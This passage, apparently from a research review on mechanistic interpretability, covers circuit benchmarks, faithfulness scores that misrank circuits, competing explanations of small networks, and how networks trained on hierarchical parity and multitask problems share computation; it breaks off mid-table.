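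They then asked four language models to act as researchers. Each model received a circuit and some examples of the task, examined the activations of each part, proposed a role for it, and ran an intervention to test that role. On frac_prevs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that the MLP block's output for x differed from its outputs for other tokens by about 2.65, while those other outputs differed from one another by at most 0.07. It guessed that the block detects x. To test this, it swapped the block's activations between x and another token. On a scale where 1 is the full effect, the swap scored about 0.97 in one direction and 0.99 in the other.

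Across the whole benchmark, the scores were:

| Model | Abstract role of each part | Role in the task | Description of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores for abstract roles are less impressive than they look, because three of the five roles apply only to MLP blocks and the other two only to attention heads. Someone who called every MLP block a "mapper" (a part that transforms each position's value separately) and every head an "aggregator" would get 104 of the 163 right, or 0.64, without examining any activations. Qwen-3-Coder barely beat that. The notes on each part's role in the task are much harder to guess, and even the best models scored below 0.6 on them. Knowing a part's abstract role can therefore leave most of what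 it does in the task unexplained.

Khan and colleagues left out IOI because the models might have read about the published circuit during training, which is another disadvantage of using a famous circuit as an answer key. They also tested three of the models on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, uses to add three numbers. The researchers had to work out the correct roles themselves with interventions. Human judges rated eight of Claude's ten descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. One circuit is too few for a firm conclusion, but success on known mechanisms doesn't guarantee success on a language model.

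### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Methods that search for circuits usually aim for high faithfulness, but searching harder won't help if a worse circuit can score higher than a better one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether worse circuits can score higher on 14 tasks. Ten came from InterpBench, so their mechanisms were known. The other four, including IOI, came from studies of pretrained language models and had only reference circuits.

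They started with the known or reference circuit for each task and made altered copies of the same size, replacing between one part and 75% of the parts with others from outside the circuit. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the full model on 100 inputs. They then measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new inputs, except on one task, where they measured accuracy instead. A pair of circuits counted as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new inputs.

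The second score always replaced ablated parts with activations from other inputs. When faithfulness used the same kind of ablation, it misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits on the language model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Many of these errors hardly matter, since in half of the misranked pairs from language models, the two circuits differed by at most one percentage point, which could easily be chance with only 100 inputs.

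Zero ablation caused much bigger errors. In Greater-Than, a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a year with a later one, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuits it ranked too high did 25.5 points worse on average. In one InterpBench task, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known mechanism and its altered copies. The average loss was 61 points.

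The problem also affected circuits from real searches. Geng and colleagues ran four circuit-finding methods on the language model tasks and compared circuits that came from the same method. Even without zero or mean ablation, faithfulness misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

They suspected that ablation was to blame, because it gives the circuit's own parts inputs they would never normally receive. To check, they chose 100 misrankings that persisted on both sets of inputs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking on both sets. They could try up to 50 restorations per misranking, some of which restored most of the missing signals, so a high success rate isn't surprising in itself. The more informative result is that restoring about 5% of the missing signals was enough in 60 cases.

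The study also shows that reference circuits vary widely in quality. The published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time, but a published circuit for completing Python documentation did so only 34% of the time. Three of the four circuit-finding methods produced circuits of the same size that did better on average. Anyone treating the published circuit as ground truth would count those improvements as errors.

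Behaviour can't replace a known mechanism as the ground truth either. In all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits found by the EAP-IG method agreed with the full model at least as often, on average, as the known mechanism did. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism, so their results show that selecting circuits by faithfulness can favour the one that behaves worse, but they don't show how often it selects the wrong mechanism.

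### Three ways to respect a hierarchy

The requirement that an explanation respect the hierarchy is too vague to test as stated, but it can be read in at least three testable ways. Suppose a network does three tasks on strings of letters. Task A is frac_prevs, task B is to check whether the previous token was an x, and task C is to give each token's position in the string. A and B both require finding the x's, but C does not, so a hierarchy would put A and B close together and C further away.

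On the first reading, closer tasks share more parts, so the circuits for A and B should overlap more with each other than either does with the circuit for C. This reading fits a tree of kinds. It would fail if the network had two x detectors, one for A and one for B. The hierarchy would then describe the tasks correctly but poorly predict what the network shares between them.

It could also fail because of how researchers extract and compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for the same Lean tasks in an ordinary transformer and a version trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. When they compared groups of connections, the circuits overlapped very little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The top ten attention heads overlapped much more, but some heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Someone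 testing the first reading could get either answer from the same networks, so they need to choose the comparison before seeing the results.

On the second reading, the network contains the results of subtasks and causally uses them. Some part of it should hold a value that marks which tokens are x, and swapping that value should change the answers to A and B as the program predicts. This reading fits a tree of steps. Presence alone is weak evidence, because researchers can often read a value from a network's activations even when nothing later in the network depends on it. If swapping the value has no effect, the network must get its answer another way, and if the value is missing, the network doesn't take that step.

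Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide a case where this would happen. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and compare the result with 1 to 10 in order, and the other two check for duplicates by counting. They then used the InterpBench technique to make 100 networks for each program, all of which were at least 96% accurate. Only the 400 networks based on the sorting programs should contain a sorted list as an intermediate result. A researcher who assumed that the task requires sorting and found no sorted list in a network should conclude that it uses a different hierarchy of steps.

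On the third reading, disabling the parts that A relies on should reduce performance more on tasks closer to A, so B should be harmed more than C. This test only requires measuring performance on each task, so researchers don't have to decide how to compare circuits. But the prediction could fail even if the distances are right. The disabled part might do something that every task needs, in which case performance would drop as much on C as on B. Backup parts, like those in the IOI circuit, might also take over and hide B's dependence on what was removed. If researchers could rule out these explanations and performance still dropped more on C than on B, the distances would be wrong for this network.

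Sheng and Fu report a related result in the network with most of its weights at zero. After further training on the combined proofs, some parts of this network belonged to the circuit for a combined proof but not to the circuits for its single steps. Ablating these parts reduced accuracy on combined proofs but had little effect on single steps. We would expect this from a tree of steps, because a combined proof depends on its steps but they don't depend on it. The result also suggests that distance is the wrong measure for such a tree. Distance is symmetric, whereas damaging the circuit for a step should harm the combined proof more than damaging the rest of the proof's circuit harms the step.

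A network can satisfy some of the three readings and fail others. If our example network has two x detectors, it fails the first reading, and it fails the third because disabling one detector leaves the other task intact. It still satisfies the second, because each task uses the result of finding the x's. Anyone who claims that a circuit respects the hierarchy therefore has to specify which reading they mean.

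### Many explanations for one network

A network that passes the second reading still might not have the hierarchy in question, because an incompatible hierarchy might also pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes the XOR of two inputs, A and B.

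They first listed every possible circuit in the network and ran each one with everything else removed. Of these, 85 got every answer right. For each of the 85, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR:

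- Compute "A or B" and "not both A and B", then check that both are true.
- Compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

For each algorithm, they assigned its intermediate results to different groups of neurons and tested each assignment with interchange interventions. Every intervention had exactly the predicted effect in 159 assignments, including at least one for each algorithm. The two algorithms are different hierarchies of steps, yet the same network perfectly satisfies the second reading for both.

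Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started with circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started with algorithms. In a bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

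Another of their experiments is more encouraging for the study of task structure. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations for each gate fell as they added gates, up to four, with no clear change beyond that. A network with more tasks has less spare capacity, which may leave fewer ways to interpret its parts. Language models do far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer competing explanations than these results suggest. But they are also far larger, which could have the opposite effect, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

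One reply to the objection is that two explanations of the same network can both be true, as when one is broad and the other detailed. Méloux and colleagues accept this in general, but they fixed the behaviour and the type of explanation in advance so that the explanations they counted would compete with each other.

They also consider the reply that an explanation only has to be useful. If it correctly predicts what the network will do and how to change it, perhaps it doesn't matter that other explanations do so equally well. This may be a good defence of interpretability, but it requires giving up premise 4. If several incompatible explanations are all acceptable, a circuit isn't wrong merely because it conflicts with a hierarchy.

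A third reply is to make the tests stricter. The 85 circuits had to work on their own, but the parts outside them didn't have to be irrelevant, as they do in the stricter InterpBench training. Méloux and colleagues recommend a similar condition, that researchers justify leaving out a part by showing its causal role. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. The 2024 proposal could supply another condition, that an explanation of one task must fit with the explanations of neighbouring tasks. That would help only if the evidence for which tasks are neighbours didn't come from the same ambiguous circuits.

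Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an explanation without trying to say what it is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task. They then check whether a variant of the first network has activations more like those of the first network or the second. If the two networks work in the same way, both outcomes should be equally likely, which gives a score of 1. If they work differently, each variant should resemble the network it came from, and the score is 0 if this always happens.

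On the task of checking a list of ten numbers, the score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method therefore separates the two approaches even though all the networks give nearly the same answers. On IOI, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 models and models from Pythia, another family of language models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies also found different IOI circuits in the two families.

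Non-uniqueness would be less of a problem if many of the competing explanations turned out to be equivalent, but it isn't clear how many would. The two XOR algorithms both fit at least one network, but they are equivalent only if they fit all the same networks. The method also requires researchers to know which parts lie outside a circuit before they can make variants. Sun and Toneva got this information for IOI from the circuits in earlier studies, so their result depends on those circuits being right.

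## Whether networks trained on hierarchical tasks carry out the hierarchy

The networks in InterpBench carry out their programs because their training penalises other ways of computing the answers. Ordinary training rewards only correct answers, so a network that learns a task with a known structure might follow that structure or reach the same answers another way. Synthetic tasks are useful for testing which happens, because researchers can choose the structure and then vary the data, the network and the training separately.

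### Three families of parity tasks

The parity of a set of bits is another name for their XOR (1 for an odd number of 1s). Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used it to define multitask sparse parity, the problem behind the 2024 post's toy tasks. As in those tasks, a single 1 among the control bits identifies the task. The answer is the parity of a small set of the remaining bits, called task bits, and each task has its own set. Suppose there are three control bits and seven task bits, and the second task uses task bits 2 and 7. One input might be:

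`010 1100101`

The second control bit is 1, so the answer is the parity of task bits 2 and 7. Both are 1, so the answer is 0. The other five task bits don't affect the answer here, but the network has to learn that from examples.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 such tasks, some much more common than others. The error on each task stayed flat for a while and then fell sharply, and the networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, explain the timing with a model that has the parity functions built in and only has to learn how strongly to use each one. From their solution, the time it takes to get halfway to the right strength is

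T = ln(S/r₀ − 1) / (2ηpS)

where p is the task's share of the data, S is the correct strength, r₀ is the strength at the start and η is the learning rate. Doubling a task's frequency therefore halves the time. Real networks are slower because they also have to find the right bits. Nam and colleagues estimated the size of this delay from a network that learned one task, and the model then predicted when a network with five tasks would learn each of them.

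Because these tasks are unrelated, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, introduced a compositional version. The tasks' sets of bits no longer overlap, and several control bits can be 1 at once. The answer is then the parity of all the selected tasks' bits together. If the first task uses bits 1 and 2 and the second uses bits 3 and 4, the same task bits give these answers:

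| Control bits | Task bits | Bits that count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1011 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 01 | 1011 | 3 and 4 | 0 |
| 11 | 1011 | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |

The composite answer in the last row is the XOR of the two simple answers, so a network could compute the simple answers first and then combine them. It could also compute the parity of all four bits directly.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) defines a third family, hierarchical sparse parity, in which the order of the steps matters. It combines results with NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose a parent task is the parity of bits 1 and 2, and its child is the NAND of the parent's answer and the parity of bits 3 and 4. On the input 1010, both parities are 1, so the child's answer is 0. On 1011, the second parity is 0, so the child's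 answer is 1. A child can have children of its own. Rearranging a chain of NANDs, unlike a chain of XORs, usually changes the function. The network receives only the bits and an arbitrary label for the task, so the input doesn't show which task is the parent of which.

### Learning a composite task from its parts

The main experiment on compositional parity had four simple tasks, each using 4 of 64 task bits, and a composite task using all 16 bits from the simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers and its own random starting weights, on all five tasks in equal proportions. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

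The composite task is hard to learn alone because there are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits from 64, compared with 635,376 ways to choose 4. And because the task is parity, a network that has found 15 of the 16 bits still can't do better than chance, so it gets little indication that it is close.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks compute the four simple parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. The second layer would then only have to learn a parity of four values. If this is right, the simple tasks are both prerequisites for learning the composite task and steps in carrying it out.

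A comparison with shallower networks gives this explanation some support. Of 40 networks with a single hidden layer of the same width, 19 learned the composite task, compared with 27 of the deeper networks. That difference could be due to chance, but the deeper networks also learned much faster. Widening the single layer to give the shallow networks about as many parameters as the deeper ones did not help, as only 16 of 40 learned the task.

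The shallow networks are a problem for the explanation too. They have no second hidden layer in which to combine the simple parities, yet nearly half of them learned the composite task with the help of the simple tasks. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that broad training must have some benefit other than combining early results in later layers. Perhaps the network just learns from the simple tasks which 16 bits matter. A deeper network could benefit in the same way, so its success doesn't prove that it carries out the simple tasks as steps.

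### Skills that share neurons

If a network kept its skills apart, someone could remove the neurons for one skill and leave another intact. Michaud and colleagues tested this with two groups of tasks that had no task bits in common. Each group had three simple tasks and a composite of those three. A hierarchy would put the groups on different branches, since neither needs any result from the other.

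The researchers ranked the neurons by how much ablating each one changed the loss on the first composite task. They then removed the least important neurons and briefly retrained the network. The retraining was too short for the network to learn a composite task from scratch, so any recovery suggested that part of the old mechanism had survived. In many networks, the researchers could partly restore the second composite task even after removing as many neurons as the first could tolerate. Some neurons were important to tasks in both groups.

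The overlap depended heavily on the random starting weights. In some networks, pruning for the first composite task permanently removed the ability to do the second. The tasks, data and architecture were the same across networks, so task structure alone can't determine how a network divides its neurons between skills.

Michaud and colleagues reduced the overlap by training the network further on only the first composite task, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then prune more neurons without losing the network's ability to do the first task, and could no longer recover the second task at any level of pruning. This extra training left out the second task, so the result shows that the penalty can remove an unwanted skill, but a network that still had to perform both tasks might not separate them.

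Pruning the language model Llama-3.2-1B to keep only its ability to predict Python code gave a similar result. After enough retraining, it made little difference whether the parts removed were those ranked least relevant or chosen at random. Python skill may be spread widely through the model. The ranking method may also be at fault, because its estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true effects of ablating residual stream dimensions, though they were much better for neurons.

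A network could still carry out the hierarchy even if its skills share neurons. Two skills can be separate computations that use different combinations of the same neurons' activations, and a neuron-by-neuron test could not tell them apart. The pruning results are evidence against the reading of "respect" on which closer tasks share more parts, at least when the parts are neurons. They don't show whether the network uses its answers to the simple tasks to do the composite task.

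### Learning order and direct shortcuts

Minniti and colleagues used hierarchical parity to find out whether the data can change the route by which a network learns the same functions. They trained networks on parents and their children, varying only how often each appeared. They counted a task as learned once the network's output had matched it closely for five evaluations in a row. Across three runs, the results were:

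| How often the child appeared for each appearance of its parent | Cases in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

All three conditions used the same functions and hierarchy. With nearly balanced data, the networks always learned the parent before the child, as we would expect if the child's computation reused the parent's. When children were five times as common, most networks learned the child first, which is consistent with computing the child's answer directly from the bits, without using the parent task.

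Their theory explains the change by treating the time to learn a task as proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency. Difficulty depends on what the network can already do, so a child becomes easier once the network has learned its parent. If the theory is right, the table also implies that, for most pairs, the shortcut of learning the child without the parent is between two and five times as hard as learning the parent.

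In natural text, the frequencies of tasks and their component steps are not balanced. A step that people rarely carry out on its own may appear almost entirely inside larger tasks. A network might then learn those tasks without learning a separate version of the step, even though a task hierarchy drawn up by hand would include it.

However, learning order is only indirect evidence of mechanism. A network might learn the parent first because it is easier, depending on two bits while the child depends on four, even if the child's circuit computes everything from scratch. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues also learned broad distinctions first, although the finer ones did not depend on them. The model of Nam and colleagues predicts when networks will learn each parity task, even though it has the parity functions built in and does not describe how a network computes them.

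The reverse order is ambiguous too. A network could compute the parent's parity internally as part of the child task before it learns to output that parity when given the parent's label. It would then seem to learn the child task first, even though its mechanism followed the hierarchy.

In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, a formula based on frequency alone fitted the learning times well (R² = 0.914). Adding depth raised R² to 0.932, and each extra level made a task take about 14% longer to learn. Minniti and colleagues interpret this as depth slowing learning mildly. They say it doesn't establish a strict order of prerequisites or show that the network reuses the results of parent tasks.

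The loss on a single task can also fall in steps that match the task's parts. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each the NAND of a parity of its own and a parity that it shared with other tasks. If the network can compute only the first parity, its average loss should be 0.5 bits. Half the time that parity is 0, so the NAND must be 1 and there is no uncertainty. The other half, the answer depends on the second parity, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The loss should be about 0.81 bits if the network can compute neither parity, and 0 if it can compute both.

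In one task that followed this pattern closely, the network learned the task's own parity by step 750, and the loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for thousands of steps before it dropped sharply. This plateau is better evidence than the order of learning because the theory predicts its specific value. But any network whose answers reflect only the first parity would have the same loss, however it computes them. Minniti and colleagues say this single run doesn't establish that the network carries out the two parts internally.

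An interchange intervention would be a more direct test. In the NAND example, a researcher would look for activations that carry the parent's answer while the network does the child task. Suppose the input is 1010, so the child's answer is 0. If the network uses the parent's answer, replacing those activations with ones from an input where bits 1 and 2 have parity 0 should change the child's answer to 1. If the network had learned a shortcut, the swap might not work for any activations. Neither parity study reports such a test on its networks.

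### Subroutines in separate subnetworks

Parity tasks also differ from language because each input is clearly labelled with the one task it requires. Michaud and colleagues found that, across the Pythia family of models, performance on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes. If models learn skills as discrete units, this suggests that predicting one token usually draws on several of them.

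Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for separate steps in tasks closer to ordinary vision and language. In one task, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes. In three images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network must pick out the image that breaks this rule. A network could learn to check "inside" and "touching" separately, or compare each image with a single template for the combination. Lepori and colleagues call the separate checks subroutines, and they call the extent to which a network separates them structural compositionality.

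To measure it, they trained networks until they could do the full task. They then froze the weights and searched for a small subset that could check one condition but not the other. A separable subroutine should pass two tests:

- The subset alone should do better when the answer depends on its own condition than when it depends on the other.
- Without the subset, the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern.

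They applied these tests to two image networks (ResNet50 and a wider version of it) and the language model BERT-Small. The language tasks depended on whether two words in a sentence, such as a subject and its verb, agreed in number. The subset passed the first test in all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, but the second test produced a statistically significant result in only 8.

The second test matters more, because searching for a subset is itself a kind of training. The search might build something that checks for "inside" from weights that the full network uses in another way. Lepori and colleagues ran the same search on networks with random weights to see how much it could produce by itself. Three of ResNet50's six results did not differ significantly from those of random networks, including both results for the task with "inside" and "touching". They also chose each search's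 settings to maximise the separation on validation data, which favours finding subroutines.

In ResNet50, how the network counts shapes can depend on the larger task. When the rule combined number with "inside", the network seemed to keep the two checks separate. When the rule combined number with "touching", only "touching" had a small separable subnetwork, and the check for number was more diffuse. The number subroutine was defined the same way in both tasks, so a task hierarchy would not have predicted this difference.

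Lepori and colleagues found that pretraining on ordinary text made BERT-Small separate its subroutines more reliably, but they found no such benefit from pretraining in the image tasks. A model already trained on many tasks may have parts that do useful steps, though it isn't clear why this would apply only to language.

Separate subnetworks aren't necessarily reusable, either. Lepori and colleagues note that an earlier study by Csordás and colleagues found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network that had learned both. But subnetworks from one part of a compositional dataset often failed on other parts. A network can therefore use different modules for different inputs, even where the hierarchy would use the same step for all of them.

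### Dynamics shared between tasks

The strongest evidence that networks reuse steps comes from recurrent networks, which process an input over time by repeatedly updating a single set of activations. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained such networks on 15 tasks from neuroscience. As in multitask parity, part of the input tells the network which task to do. Four of the tasks involve responding to a direction on a circle:

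| | Direction stays visible | Direction disappears before the response |
|---|---|---|
| Respond in the same direction | DelayPro | MemoryPro |
| Respond in the opposite direction | DelayAnti | MemoryAnti |

Each of these tasks shares one feature with the task beside it and another with the task above or below it. A tree would have to split the tasks by one feature first and repeat the other on both branches, so a general graph describes the tasks better.

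Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activation that stay the same as long as the input does. To remember a direction, a network can use a ring of fixed points, with a different one for each direction. The researchers call such a reusable pattern of behaviour a dynamical motif. To see whether two tasks shared a motif, they changed the task input from one to the other in small steps and tracked the fixed points. They counted the motif as shared if the fixed points moved smoothly.

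By this measure, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti used the same ring to hold a direction in memory. DelayAnti and ReactPro, a task that requires an immediate response in the same direction as the stimulus, had quite different dynamics, and the relevant fixed point jumped partway through the blending. Driscoll and colleagues point out that a different path between the two inputs might have been smooth. Their method can therefore support a claim that two tasks share a motif, but it can't rule out that they do.

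The researchers also disabled groups of units. Disabling a group active in delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response, and disabling a group involved in reversing directions left the dynamics of MemoryPro almost unchanged. This fits the reading of "respect" in which damage affects closely related tasks more than distant ones. The match isn't perfect, since some boundaries between groups were arbitrary and the researchers sometimes had to disable two groups together.

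Driscoll and colleagues tested whether a network could learn a new task by combining parts of tasks it had already learned. They trained networks on DelayAnti and MemoryPro, which between them contain both features of MemoryAnti. They then trained only the weights that carry the new task's label into the network and froze the rest. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks trained only on DelayPro and MemoryPro, neither of which involves reversing a direction, learned it much more slowly. They still reused their memory ring but developed new dynamics for the reversal.

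Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the sharing, which also appeared in networks nearly ten times larger and with no noise in their inputs or units. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the networks learned modular dynamics because the tasks have a modular structure, although the way training adjusts the weights may also contribute. But some tasks had their own dynamics, so even in these networks researchers had to measure which tasks shared a motif.

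The network's design affected whether the sharing was visible in single units. Motifs lined up with groups of units in networks whose units could take only positive values. When units could also take negative values, the researchers found similar relationships between tasks but no matching groups of units. They attribute the alignment to positive activations combined with a training penalty on activity. The parity networks that Michaud and colleagues pruned also had units that could not go negative, but their original training had no such penalty, which may be one reason their skills overlapped.

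Other researchers have since built on these tasks. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* (2024) uses the four tasks in the table to study how a separate control signal might reconfigure a network's dynamics. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (2025) includes the full set of 15 and notes that the shared structures are a starting point for interpreting such networks. It would be useful to know whether transformers share steps this way, but these methods depend on a state that settles over time, so they can't be applied directly to transformers.

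### Recovering the steps of number naming

Minniti and colleagues tested an ordinary three-layer transformer on turning the digits of a number, such as 346, into its English name, "three hundred forty six". A short program can do this by splitting the number into groups of three digits, finding the word for each digit, and adding "hundred" and "thousand" where needed. The network learned from only 300 numbers.

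Researchers tried to recover a network's steps from its training history. At many points in training, they measured how much each update to a layer helped with each prediction, then grouped predictions that benefited at the same times. This gave 13 groups. They then built a smaller model with one unit per group and trained it to reproduce the outputs of the network's layers. Each unit is active when its group's computation is needed.

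Given the correct words so far, the recovered model chose the same next word as the network 84.7% of the time. Their accuracy alone could explain most of this agreement. On the same test, the network was right 93.1% of the time and the recovered model 86.3%. Two models with those accuracies and independent errors would both be right, and so agree, 80.3% of the time (0.931 × 0.863). When they produced whole names by themselves, the network got 70.3% right and the recovered model 45.7%.

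Some parts of the recovered model did have a clear role, such as responding when the current group of digits has a hundreds digit. The model also had connections that passed one unit's result to another, and deleting all of them reduced its accuracy by 8 percentage points. But the connections were deleted from the recovered model, so this doesn't show that the original network passes the same results between the same steps. Minniti and colleagues also say that the connections are not a unique circuit for the network.

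The recovered model had no clear part for handling zeros inside a number, as in 3002, and the original network made its largest errors on such numbers. The network may have handled these zeros in a way too diffuse for the method to detect, or it may have failed to learn a step the task requires.

### Training towards a known structure

Balanced data and a second hidden layer seem to make it easier for a network to learn a composite task through its parts, but neither forces it to. A training objective can encourage this more directly. Minniti and colleagues tested this with a number-naming program they wrote, which had 20 operations arranged in ten levels. They built a model whose connections followed the program, then trained an ordinary ten-layer transformer on the same 300 numbers, adding a penalty when a layer's output differed from what the program-based model computed at the corresponding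 level. After training, the transformer worked without the program-based model.

| Numbers tested | Ordinary training | Training towards the program |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set of 16,384 numbers | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Numbers with zeros between other digits, such as 3002 | 61.7% | 89.0% |
| Numbers of 1,000 or more whose last three digits are between 001 and 099, such as 42,017 | 50.5% | 89.9% |

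The percentages are for complete names with no mistakes. The gains were largest where the network had to combine steps in ways rare in its training data, where we would expect the program's structure to help most.

After this training, each of the transformer's layers resembled its assigned level of the program more than any other level. This was not true of the network given ordinary training, although it still named 84.9% of the numbers correctly. Good performance alone therefore didn't produce the program's arrangement, but the ordinary network might have used the same algorithm with its steps in different layers.

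It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the arrangement itself. The program-based model got 97.8% of names right, so its internal values may have helped just by carrying more information about the correct answers. Minniti and colleagues mention two controls that could separate these explanations, shuffling the levels and shuffling the examples, but report no results for either. The comparison also used only one set of random starting weights, and the pruning experiments on parity networks show how much those can matter.

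## Measuring how much computation two tasks share

A language model doesn't come with a list of which tasks are built from which, so for premise 3 researchers need a number, computed from the model, that reflects how much computation two tasks share. *A starting point for making sense of task structure (in machine learning)* lists twelve candidates. It notes that most of them aren't distances in the mathematical sense, and that the value for one pair of tasks means little until we compare it with the values for other pairs.

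### Activations, training and gradients

The simplest measure compares activations. If ā_A is the model's average activation at some middle layer over the inputs of task A, then

d(A, B) = ‖ā_A − ā_B‖

is small when the two tasks put the model in a similar state. But activations also reflect the language, topic and layout of the text, so two tasks can look close because their inputs look alike.

*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (2026) removes what its 22 tasks have in common by measuring how far each attention head's activation on one task departs from the average over all of them. It then compares tasks by the cosine between their lists of departures, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Five groups of tasks recurred across nine models, and the broadest split, between formal or structured tasks and the rest, was the same in every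 model. An easier and a harder set of science questions were grouped together in all nine. The paper attributes this to a single multiple-choice mechanism, but the two sets also share a format and a subject, so the result can't separate shared computation from similar inputs.

Probe transfer looks for a particular concept in the activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads the concept from them, and the measure is

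T(A → B) = accuracy on task B of a probe trained on task A

For example, researchers could train a probe to tell true English sentences from false ones, then test it on Spanish sentences. High accuracy on the Spanish sentences suggests that the model represents truth similarly in both languages, but doesn't show that the model uses this representation in either. The measure also only works for tasks that share a concept.

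Other measures look at learning. In the post's version of fine-tuning transfer, researchers train the model further on A, then briefly on B, and compare it with a model that spent the same number of steps on B alone:

d(A, B) = P(B | B, then B) − P(B | A, then B)

P is performance on B after the listed training. A small difference means training on A helped almost as much as training on B.

Gradient similarity needs no extra training. The gradient g_A lists how the loss on task A would change with a small change to each of the model's weights, and the measure is the cosine of two gradients:

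s(A, B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

A training step on A changes the weights by −ηg_A, where η is the learning rate, so it changes the loss on B by about −η(g_A · g_B). If the cosine between the gradients is positive, a small step on A also lowers the loss on B. Gradient similarity is therefore a kind of fine-tuning transfer, measured over a single small step.

Both measures detect whether two tasks benefit from the same changes, not whether they use the same parts. Two tasks might both depend on one head but need it to change in opposite directions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that sharing components can hurt performance. It reports experiments on 24 pairs of tasks, in which models were fine-tuned on one task and tested on the other. The more the tasks' 400 most important components overlapped,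 the more performance on the second task fell. Freezing the shared components during training recovered some of the lost performance, so the overlap was at least partly responsible. The post's formula would therefore put tasks with high overlap far apart, unless the brief training on B repaired the damage.

### Clustering predictions by gradient

Researchers can also compare the gradients of single predictions, which avoids having to choose the tasks by hand. In a 2023 study of scaling, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a Pythia model with 19 million parameters predicted confidently and correctly, computed a gradient for each, and sorted the tokens into 400 clusters by the angle between their gradients. One cluster contained various numbers that each continued a numerical sequence.

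Most clusters, though, contained predictions of the same token. The researchers found that the predictions in these clusters usually shared a coherent reason as well. But a gradient depends on both the token and how the model arrives at it, so the clusters may partly reflect the shared token. The method also puts each prediction in exactly one cluster, although the same study suggests that most tokens draw on several skills. Michaud and colleagues called the method "neither very principled nor scalable" and thought that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more realistic than the flat list of skills it produces.

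Later methods address some of these problems. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) splits gradients into separate directions and tracks each one through training. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this identified the skill of carrying, which clustering by loss curves had missed. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters the predictions of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model using a related quantity called susceptibility. It finds evidence that the clusters persist in larger models, but nobody has yet demonstrated the analysis on the largest models.

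### Comparing the effects of ablation

Suppose researchers ablate four attention heads one at a time and record how much performance each of three tasks loses:

| Task | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
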